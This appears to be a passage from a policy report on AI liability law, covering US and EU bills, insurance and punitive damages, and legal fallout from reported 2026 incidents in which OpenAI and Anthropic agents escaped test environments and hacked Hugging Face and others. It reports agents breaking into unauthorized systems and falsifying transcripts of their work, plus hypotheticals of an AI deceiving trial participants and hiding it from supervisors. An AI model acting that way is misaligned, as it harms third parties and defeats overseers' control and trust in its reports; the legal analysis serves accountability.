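Ball wants several private bodies to compete, so that lobbyists cannot concentrate on a single regulator. But a developer could choose the most lenient one. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a careless body's license, and all its members would then lose their protection. Developers would have a reason to avoid a body with a poor reputation. But the penalty is so drastic that the commission might hesitate to use it. It would be easier to make each body deposit money that it would forfeit for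 a careless audit.

California's SB 813 would have put a version of this plan into law. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit where Ball became a fellow, supported the bill. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said certified companies would pose less risk than the industry standard. The bill did not pass the legislature in 2025, and Fathom planned a revised version for 2026 with a different kind of legal protection. The FRONTIER Act also relies on licensed private verifiers, but it gives legal immunity to the verifiers, not to developers.

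Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warn that even a liability shield with demanding conditions would reduce companies' incentive to do more than the conditions require and could freeze safety practices at an early stage. The danger is greatest if the standards are slow to change, so it would be smaller with a private body that updated them every few months than with a statute.

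### The RISE Act: tools for professionals

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from liability when licensed professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers, use their AI tools to serve clients. PYMNTS reports that developers would first have to publish key design specifications and a model card, which describes a model's abilities and limits.

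The developer would also have to give professionals plain guidance on how to use the tool and where it might fail. According to congress.wiki (2025), the developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering an important new way the tool could fail. If it missed the deadline and someone was harmed afterward, it would lose its protection. The bill also would not protect developers from liability for reckless or intentional wrongdoing.

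The bill makes some sense because a professional can check a tool's advice and already owes the client a duty of care. If an AI tool misses a tumor that the radiologist should have seen, the patient can sue the radiologist. But if the tumor was so faint that a careful radiologist would have relied on the tool, the radiologist was not negligent and the developer is immune. The patient would then probably receive nothing, even if the developer had tested the tool badly.

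The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Lummis introduced it and had not advanced by that November. It will lapse in January unless it passes first.

### The AI LEAD Act: a federal product liability law

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers in federal court. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists four grounds for a claim: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability. To prove a defective design, the plaintiff would have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible.

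This would settle whether an AI app is a product, the question Judge Conway faced in *Garcia*. Plaintiffs could also use circumstantial evidence to show a defect, if the harm was of a kind that such defects ordinarily cause. Developers could not use their terms of service to make users give up their rights, and they could not argue that a danger was obvious to a child.

Deployers would be liable if they substantially changed a system without permission or deliberately misused it. Otherwise, a deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it, as long as the developer was solvent and within the court's jurisdiction. If the developer went bankrupt, as Character.AI did, victims could continue their claims against a business that had used its model.

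According to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill would not prescribe particular safety measures. Its supporters include the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and several children's and AI safety groups. Critics say its standards are too vague to guide developers and that it may stifle innovation.

The bill would also apply to any suit filed after its enactment, even if the harm happened earlier. This would help families who have not yet sued, but it is hard to justify as deterrence because developers cannot change what they have already done. Congress has not passed the bill.

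### The CLAIM Act and the problem of intent

Representative Lori Trahan, who also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on October 7, 2026. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue when they are harmed by an AI system they never chose to use, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A hospital that loses its records to someone else's coding agent, for example, has no contract with the agent's developer and could not have read its warnings.

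Under the draft CLAIM Act, a developer could be liable even if it had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc, so the hospital could rely on strict liability instead of negligence. The bill is still a draft, but its chances in the House should improve when Trahan's party takes control in January.

A week earlier, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) explains in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Developers would be liable if they failed to place reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.

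The senators' bill responds to a gap in existing law. The main federal hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to establish when an agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to attack. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This would not be true in every case, since a victim could still win a negligence suit if the developer had been careless.

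### Declaring frontier development abnormally dangerous

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has gone further with a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. The bill would declare the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, like blasting with dynamite, and make developers strictly liable for the catastrophes that result.

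Courts could in theory reach the same result without a statute, by considering how large a risk is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much it benefits society. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts seldom extend this kind of strict liability to new activities, and usually don't apply it to a dangerous object after its maker has sold it.

The ARCH Act uses nearly the same thresholds as Illinois's SB 3444, but to impose liability rather than limit it. It covers catastrophes that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, cause more than $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. If an accident killed 110 people, the ARCH Act would make the developer pay even if it had been careful, whereas a careless developer could be immune under SB 3444.

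If one developer's models caused 100 deaths over 12 months, the act would apply to all of them, even if they happened in separate events. However, the first family to sue may have no way of knowing about the other 99 deaths.

Victims could sue any frontier developer in the chain that produced the model, including one that released a base model for others to modify. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Deployers, ordinary users and universities would not be liable under the act, though other laws would still apply to them. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to their customers.

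The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence about training and safety decisions is inside a laboratory. A milder companion bill, the institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would address this by classifying frontier models as products and requiring developers to keep records of tests and incidents for at least six years. If a developer could not produce a relevant record, the court could assume that the record would have helped the plaintiff. The bill also covers smaller injuries, and it would probably be easier to pass than a law that treats AI research as a hazard comparable to dynamite.

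Neither model bill requires insurance, although the ARCH Act applies to the losses that companies are least able to pay. The judgment-proof problem would therefore remain.

### Should liability come first?

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be the main tool of AI policy because frontier developers impose risks on other people without paying for them, and liability corrects this directly. He contrasts AI with climate change. A factory's carbon emissions are easy to measure, but tracing a particular flood to them is almost impossible, so a tax works better than lawsuits. With AI, the risk a laboratory creates is hard to measure in advance, but the harm will more often be traceable to a particular system.

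He was replying to van der Merwe and colleagues, who had proposed in the online journal *Lawfare* that liability play a smaller role. They value lawsuits because courts can respond to new technology case by case, and because industry would find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. Lawsuits can also push companies to do more than the rules require. But if they had to choose, they would probably pick regulation over liability.

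In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues for strict liability because courts applying negligence law seldom consider whether a developer should have released a model at all. He compares this to a case in which a driver hits someone with an SUV. The court will consider whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Under negligence law, a developer that runs the usual safety tests can therefore owe nothing, even if those tests are inadequate and its model causes great harm.

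Strict liability would also reward developers for inventing better precautions. Regulators can require companies to adopt existing methods, but they cannot easily require them to invent new ones. This is one of Weil's best points, since nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe.

The *Lawfare* article cautions that liability depends on each company's own judgment of the risk. The developers that release the most dangerous models may be the ones most overconfident about their safety. A required test applies to overconfident developers too. Lawsuits are also slow, and most end in settlements, so they produce few precedents. A company may avoid investigating a danger for fear that its records will help a plaintiff.

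Weil answers that legislatures could announce strict liability before any accident occurs, so companies would not have to wait for precedents. Strict liability would also weaken companies' incentive to remain ignorant, because plaintiffs would no longer need records showing carelessness. He proposes compulsory insurance to counter overconfidence, because it would bring in an outside company with its own money at stake.

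Van der Merwe and colleagues also disagree with Weil about innovation. They note that AI may bring large benefits to people who never pay the developer. A developer that has to pay for all the harm its AI causes but cannot charge for all the benefits may abandon a worthwhile project. Weil would address this with grants, tax credits and prizes for useful research. That is sensible in principle, but courts could impose strict liability without Congress ever providing the subsidies.

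Weil believes that while the science is immature, no rules short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of ability could ensure safety. He may be right, but a rule can be worthwhile without ensuring safety. If an independent test costs $5 million and prevents $20 million in expected harm, a regulator should require it even if most of the danger remains.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Weil accepts that some direct regulation may be necessary for open-weight models and for defenses against foreign governments' hackers, and that nobody could sue over some harms, such as AI-driven election interference. The *Lawfare* authors want liability to continue after regulation arrives. Their ordering seems right for catastrophes, because companies cannot pay for the largest ones, while Weil's is more attractive for accidents they can afford.

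### Punitive damages for near-catastrophes

Weil proposes using punitive damages to address disasters so large that nobody could pay for them. When a smaller accident shows that a developer took a catastrophic risk, the court would make the developer pay for that risk as well as for the actual harm. Courts now use punitive damages mainly to punish malicious or reckless behavior.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 in harm, or $10 million in total. The system's behavior suggests that with a more ambitious goal, it might have waited for a chance to do far more damage.

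Suppose the jury finds that an accident of this kind carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is

1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion.

The developer would pay $1 billion in punitive damages on top of the $10 million, and each participant would receive $10.1 million. Weil's own figure is a 0.2% chance, or 1 in 500, which doubles the punitive damages to $2 billion.

If 1,000 such near misses occur for every catastrophe, and victims win every case, developers would pay a total of $1 trillion, which is the cost of the catastrophe. If near misses are rarer, each payment would have to be larger to cover that cost. The table assumes a developer that can pay up to $20 billion.

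| Near misses for each $1 trillion catastrophe | Punitive damages needed each time | Share the developer could pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 billion | All |
| 100 | $10 billion | All |
| 10 | $100 billion | Less than a fifth |

Weil acknowledges this limit. If near misses are rare, he would consider requiring official approval before release, as with new medicines. A model that behaved well until it had a chance to seize control might produce no near misses.

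If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the punitive damages would fall from $1 billion to $10 million. Expert witnesses could easily disagree that much. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate such risks, and must do so before any accident has given them evidence. But a regulator can order an obviously useful test without choosing between those two estimates, whereas a jury needs a number to calculate the damages.

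Existing doctrine is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which the trial participants might be unable to prove. A $1 billion award would also be 100 times the actual harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the actual harm would satisfy the Constitution. Weil would have legislatures change the recklessness requirement if courts did not, but legislation cannot override a constitutional limit. He notes that some precedents allow higher ratios.

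Causation would remain hard to prove even under strict liability, because victims of hackers may never learn whose model the criminals used. It would be easier to prove in the clinical trial example, because everyone knows which system recruited the participants. Punitive damages would therefore work best for accidents where a developer's or deployer's own system misbehaves, and least well for hidden misuse by strangers.

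Large payments would also give developers a reason to prevent embarrassing small accidents in ways that don't make catastrophes less likely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil responds that he would award punitive damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. A jury would find that hard to judge. Developers might also pay victims to settle quietly, so the plan would work better alongside a duty to report incidents to the government.

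### What compulsory insurance would add

Punitive damages do little to deter a company that could not pay them. Weil would therefore also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous abilities. If no insurer offered an affordable policy and investors would not put up enough money to cover potential losses instead, the developer could not deploy the model, so the insurer's decision would work much like a license.

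Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Politico that compulsory insurance would encourage insurers to assess the risks realistically. It would also give developers an immediate cost to reduce, since a developer that might ignore a possible lawsuit five years away would notice a $40 million difference in this year's premium.

However, several states, including California and New York, generally do not let insurers pay punitive damages, because the punishment is meant to fall on the wrongdoer. A legislature that adopted both of Weil's ideas, punitive damages and insurance, would have to make an exception, or the insurance would cover the clinical trial's $10 million but not the $1 billion in punitive damages.

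The nuclear industry has a precedent for compulsory insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance but caps their liability. If the costs of an accident exceed a plant's own policy, operators share further costs through a common pool. Insurance pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, according to PPC Land.

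Weil opposes copying the cap. He argues that it leaves the public with the risk of the largest accidents, which makes sense only if safety rules already control that risk. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but not yet a frontier model.

### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can make accidents more likely because an insured company has less to lose, an effect economists call moral hazard. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite this effect.

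Trout finds that they can help most where companies would otherwise take too little care, whether because the companies cannot pay for the damage, face intense competition, or have managers who underestimate rare disasters. All of these plausibly apply to frontier developers. He expects the greatest benefit for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders. Customers can stop buying from a company that makes bad products, but the victims of an epidemic have no such influence over the developer whose model helped cause it.

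Insurers make an activity safer only if they can see the danger and profit from reducing it. In the 19th century, boiler insurers sent engineers to inspect their customers' boilers, because explosions were expensive and an engineer could recognize a corroded plate. Insurers that cover company directors against lawsuits have usually monitored them much less, because good management is harder to measure and a demanding insurer may lose customers to a cheaper one.

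Frontier AI lies somewhere between the two. An insurer could check whether a developer protects its model weights or limits what its agents can do, but would find it much harder to judge whether a model has a hidden dangerous goal. It also has no long record of past catastrophes for calculating premiums.

Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI safer, but that the market will probably need help from policy. One option is to require developers to insure against catastrophic risks but not routine ones. This would encourage them to form a specialized insurer or a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Because each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, it would have a reason to insist that they take precautions.

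He would not let a developer meet the mandate with a pure captive, an insurance company that the developer owns and that covers only the developer's risks. A captive can help a developer save for losses, but it provides no independent judgment. If the developer's managers underestimate a danger, the captive probably will too.

### How insurers treat AI losses

Many insurers have been trying to limit their exposure to AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, using forms from the insurance data company Verisk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI losses more widely, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions.

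Insurers especially fear many claims at once. A large insurer can survive a $400 million loss at one company, with help from its other customers' premiums. But if thousands of businesses use the same model, a single fault could injure customers at all of them on the same day. The insurer cannot spread that risk by selling more policies to businesses that rely on the model.

Some insurers sell policies for AI errors. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems for several years, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from malfunctioning chatbots. These policies suit a business whose chatbot gives customers the wrong price, but they are far too small to cover a catastrophe.

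Frontier developers have also struggled to buy enough insurance. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of coverage for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 3% of the $10 billion accident in the worked example.

If a legislature immediately required $10 billion of coverage, insurers might refuse to sell it, and the mandate would become a ban on new frontier models. A refusal would not prove that a model was unsafe, because insurers also reject risks simply for lack of data, though Weil might welcome the delay as a sign that the models were too dangerous. A legislature could instead start with a few hundred million dollars and raise the requirement as insurers gained experience. Developers would remain underinsured against the largest accidents in the meantime,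 so the legislature would still need safety rules that do not depend on developers' ability to pay.

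## The 2026 hacks by AI agents as a test of the rules

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had left test environments and broken into other organizations' computers. These incidents are the closest real equivalent so far to a coding agent wiping a hospital's records, although nobody is known to have been physically hurt.

### What happened and who disclosed it

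The best-documented victim is Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with the usual safeguards turned off. Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) says the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. A lawsuit summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) alleges that about 700 agents took part and obtained confidential information, including credentials for Hugging Face's live systems. The July 5, 7, 10 and 11 dates below come from the same lawsuit.

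| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's agents flood RubyGems, a registry of free code, with hundreds of packages |
| June | An OpenAI agent gets into an Australian government health portal |
| July 5 | OpenAI takes a compromised part of its test environment offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack |
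| July 10 and 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI admits that its agents did it |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publish reports on the attack |

The public learned of the attack within a week and learned who was responsible 11 days after it began. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

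The other two incidents took longer to become public. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that some of the RubyGems packages tried to steal users' credentials. The breach of the Australian health portal and OpenAI's role in the RubyGems attack became public only after the Hugging Face attack, so the delay was more than two weeks for the portal and more than six weeks for RubyGems. Bot Mutiny reports that Australia learned of the breach by email.

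Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

There were many smaller cases. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and it has warned dozens of organizations that its agents entered their systems. Some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Organizations that had not noticed an intrusion had to rely on OpenAI to tell them about it.

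### Did California's law require a report?

The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody, so it fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting a loss of control.

OpenAI might have owed a report anyway under the law's rule on deceptive models, because some of the agents falsified the transcripts of their own work, as LawAI notes. The exception for tests that provoke deception may not apply, since these tests were designed to measure hacking. But the deception would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and LawAI thinks a developer cannot judge that with confidence. A developer in doubt has little reason to conclude that it must report itself.

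Another gap in SB 53 is that it covers only incidents involving a frontier model. An internal OpenAI model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and the public does not know whether its training exceeded the threshold of 10^26 operations. As training becomes more efficient, models below that threshold will be able to do similar damage.

Even if a report had been required, the state might not have learned much from it. According to LawAI, the developer has to give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies as reportable, any internal use of the model, and a "short and plain" description. The Office of Emergency Services can't order a technical investigation or demand a follow-up report.

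Executive Order N-9-26 directs state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a definition of reportable incidents that covers cases like this one. The proposed FRONTIER Act would also cover such cases. LawAI wants developers to report any case in which a model circumvents its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, even if no harm results. LawAI would also let the state compel records and testimony.

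LawAI's proposal has the advantage that developers can observe whether an agent attacked someone, whereas they can only guess at changes in catastrophic risk. A broader definition would produce more reports, but a state office could manage to read about 80 incidents at one of the largest developers.

### The EU's definition of a serious incident

Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack under Article 55 of the AI Act depends on the definition of a serious incident, which covers four kinds of harm:

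- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A large hack does not fit this list easily. EU law does not currently treat Hugging Face as critical infrastructure, and there is no public evidence of a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. That leaves harm to property, which LawAI thinks probably means physical objects. Read literally, the definition would not require a report on stolen credentials.

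The mismatch arose because legislators wrote the definition for AI systems built for a particular purpose, such as software that helps run a power station. They added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 without adapting the definition.

The Commission has tried to close the gap through its guidelines, which treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, requires a report if a model's involvement led "directly or indirectly" to such a breach. These passages evidently cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, such as the theft of its weights, because the guidelines' examples include a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment.

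This reading makes sense, because the duty exists so that regulators learn about dangers they can't see for themselves, and the EU's Court of Justice considers a law's purpose as well as its wording. But neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court, and a judge might reasonably tell the Commission to ask legislators for a better definition.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident and has not disclosed whether it reported the breach in Australia. Hugging Face had already detected the attack on its own systems, so regulators would probably have heard about it anyway. Regulators depend far more on developers' reports when victims have not noticed an incident or cannot trace it to a developer.

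### Does the AI Act cover testing?

Some lawyers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic had no duty to file a report because the act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews article, quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as saying it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service.

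A Commission official interpreted the act differently, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce it during testing but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The attack on Hugging Face affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a better argument that the act should cover escapes than that it already does. A model that breaks into a European company's servers has an effect in Europe, but its developer has not offered it to anyone there.

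The Commission has a better argument about Hugging Face, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already publicly available when the agents broke in. LawAI points out that a model can trigger the reporting duty by contributing indirectly to an incident. Once Sol's involvement had triggered that duty, OpenAI would also have had to tell the AI Office about the internal model, even though it never intended to release that model. The internal model was the main attacker, so a report that omitted it would make little sense.

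That argument is weaker for the RubyGems attack, which came before Sol's release. Some legal writers think that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, although the rules can be enforced only after launch. On that view, the duty could also cover earlier incidents if they involved such a model. An attack that involved only internal models might still fall outside the duty, even though internal models may be a developer's most capable.

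### What Hugging Face could claim

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim for compensation, but it apparently has neither sued OpenAI nor announced a settlement. The two companies worked together on the response to the attack.

In a negligence suit, Hugging Face would have good evidence of carelessness. OpenAI removed safeguards from models that it knew could hack, and it allegedly resumed the tests two days after taking a compromised system offline. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, so it would probably reply that nobody had foreseen an attack on this scale.

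Hugging Face may find it harder to show a kind of loss that negligence law covers. It probably spent money mainly on investigating the attack, replacing credentials and securing its systems, and American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. In 2019, for example, California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income because of a gas leak near Los Angeles but had suffered no property damage. Hugging Face would argue that the agents had interfered with its own servers and data, which is closer to property damage.

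Contract law would help only some victims. If OpenAI had an account with Hugging Face, the terms of service probably forbade unauthorized access, so Hugging Face could claim that OpenAI broke them. Hugging Face's customers could complain to Hugging Face under their own contracts, which usually limit what they can recover. A programmer who lost a password through a malicious RubyGems package probably had no relevant contract with OpenAI, and Australians whose health records were on the portal probably didn't either.

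### Hacking laws and the question of intent

Computer-misuse laws can fill part of this gap because they let victims recover the cost of responding to an intrusion. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires a loss of at least $5,000 for such a suit. It also requires that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, and OpenAI's staff did not intend to hack Hugging Face. LawAI sees a plausible argument for applying the law to agents but thinks courts would have to resolve difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility.

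California's hacking law covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else to access it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, relied on this law when it sued OpenAI on September 29. It also cited AB 316, which bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously.

AB 316 does not solve LASST's main problem, because a plaintiff still has to prove knowledge. OpenAI can accept responsibility for whatever its agents did and still deny that it knew they were entering Hugging Face's systems. LASST argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. But knowing that agents have misbehaved inside a test is different from knowing that they will attack a particular company.

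Courts have yet to decide whether an AI agent's recorded reasoning can count as the company's knowledge and so supply the knowledge that is missing here. According to the complaint, one agent described the plan as "clearly infrastructure hacking". If a human employee had written that, a court might attribute the employee's knowledge to the company, but an AI agent is not an employee or a legal person.

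Some experts doubt that the agents rebelled. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, as saying, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." His description makes OpenAI look more responsible, because it had set the task the agents were pursuing. But it does not prove that OpenAI intended the attack, since the company had not told the agents to attack anyone else to complete the task.

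LASST also has to show that it was harmed itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief officials and the public on the attack. AB 316 refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so OpenAI may argue that only Hugging Face can use it. LASST is seeking a court order against further unauthorized access, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### California's suit against OpenAI

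California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on November 16. He says in his complaint that the company responded to his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, and of breaching the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing. Because he based the case on these older laws rather than SB 53, he does not have to show that the attack met SB 53's definition of an incident or that OpenAI intended to hack anyone.

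The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to reduce the danger, surrender profits, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. The penalties would total $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, or $2.5 billion if it counted one for each of a million misled Californians. The complaint does not seek damages for Hugging Face.

OpenAI said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure lends this some support. But a court may find it easier to conclude that OpenAI should have foreseen the problem if it is common.

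Fifteen states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General. On September 28, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. The Federal Trade Commission reportedly demanded on October 14 that OpenAI and Anthropic provide documents about safety incidents.

### The European Commission's questions

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, announced that the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to developers of the most advanced models. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor their models' use. One security question is whether models run in environments they cannot escape, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged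 them insufficient.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or be delayed until January. Stanciuc relays the view of Bloomberg's sources that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On this theory, the narrow definition of a serious incident might not matter, because the duty to assess risks is separate from the duty to report, but the dispute over whether the act covers testing would remain.

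The Commission also wants to know whether the agents hit any organizations based in the EU. If they did, that would strengthen its argument that the escapes affected the EU market. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies, so it has not found that either company broke the law.

The Commission's independent scientific advisers warned Virkkunen in October that many incidents might be going unreported. A fine for the hacks would not fix that, and might make other developers less willing to report incidents. Under the Code of Practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests also protecting those who report incidents from sanctions, as aviation regulators do.

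### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Senators Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act, a US bill on civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents, directly addresses the problem of intent. Senators from both parties argued that such liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

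The bill's requirement of "reasonable limits" on a model's hacking abilities resembles a negligence standard, so a court would focus on the developer's precautions rather than on whether anyone intended the attack. That standard suits civil claims well. If the bill had been in force in July, Hugging Face could have sued over weak safeguards without proving that anyone at OpenAI knew where the agents were going.

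A reasonableness standard is more controversial as a basis for criminal punishment, because serious crimes usually require at least recklessness. LawAI wants Congress to amend the existing hacking law to cover developers and deployers who recklessly cause unauthorized access through agents. In a case like OpenAI's, prosecutors would then focus on what the company's managers knew when they resumed the tests on July 7. Under a reasonableness standard, poor monitoring might be enough for a conviction even if no manager had noticed anything wrong.

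The bill could also discourage useful testing. A developer has to remove some safeguards to learn how well a model can hack, and the AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable models. If "reasonable limits" applied to the model itself, a careful developer might fear prosecution for running such a test. Congress could avoid this by applying the limits to the test environment. Developers could then study dangerous models as long as they took proper care to contain them.

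A company that fears prosecution also has a strong reason to keep quiet about an attack that nobody has traced to it. A duty to report would counter this only if the penalty for hiding an incident were worse than the likely penalty for the incident itself. Congress could also reduce the criminal penalties for developers that promptly notify the victim and the authorities, and still let the victim sue for its losses.

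## How the rules differ, shown on one accident

The hacks of 2026 injured nobody, so they did not test most of the rules on catastrophes and compensation. An invented accident makes the differences between the rules easier to see.

Suppose an American developer with $20 billion in annual revenue hires an outside auditor to examine a new model. The auditor warns in writing that agents running on the model sometimes break into computers they have no permission to use when this helps them finish a task. The developer, racing a competitor, releases the model anyway. A software company then uses the model to build an agent that manages refrigerated warehouses. Six weeks after the release, while trying to repair one customer's cooling system, the agent breaks into the controls of hundreds of other warehouses and shuts many of them down.

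Businesses lose $2 billion. Of this, $1.5 billion is spoiled stock, wrecked equipment and erased data, and $500 million is sales lost by shops waiting for deliveries. A leak of ammonia, a common industrial coolant, seriously injures 12 people who live near one of the warehouses.

The table places the accident in each jurisdiction in turn and treats every law or bill as fully in force, though some could not apply together. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois audit law among the state statutes that the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause targets. SB 3444, the Illinois immunity bill, would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. That bill has stalled. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that it went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee in May. The ARCH Act is the Future of Life Institute's model bill for strict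 liability.

| | Before release | Who must report the accident | Largest penalty | Can the 12 injured people recover? | Can the businesses recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a safety framework and risk summary; yearly audit of compliance | Developer, within 72 hours | $1 million, if it broke its framework or another duty | Yes, if they prove negligence or a defect under older law | The same for property; probably not for the shops' lost sales |
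| EU law | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report on the model to the AI Office | Developer, within 2 or 5 days under the code | $600 million | Probably, without proving fault | Not under the product liability rules; only under contract or national fault law |
| Chinese law | File the model if the public can use it | Companies whose networks were hit, within hours | About $1.4 million, plus suspension | Yes, if they prove fault or a defective product | Yes for property, if they prove fault |
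| FRONTIER Act | Framework, yearly audit, and assessment by a licensed verifier | Developer, within 72 hours | $1 million a day, if it broke its framework or another duty | As in Illinois | As in Illinois |
| SB 3444 | Nothing compulsory; a protocol and report earn immunity | Nobody | None | Perhaps, even for mere negligence | Only if the developer was reckless |
| ARCH Act | Nothing | Nobody | $5 million per violation; no limit if critical infrastructure was disrupted | Probably, without proving fault | Yes for property, without proving fault |

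### What the warning changes before release

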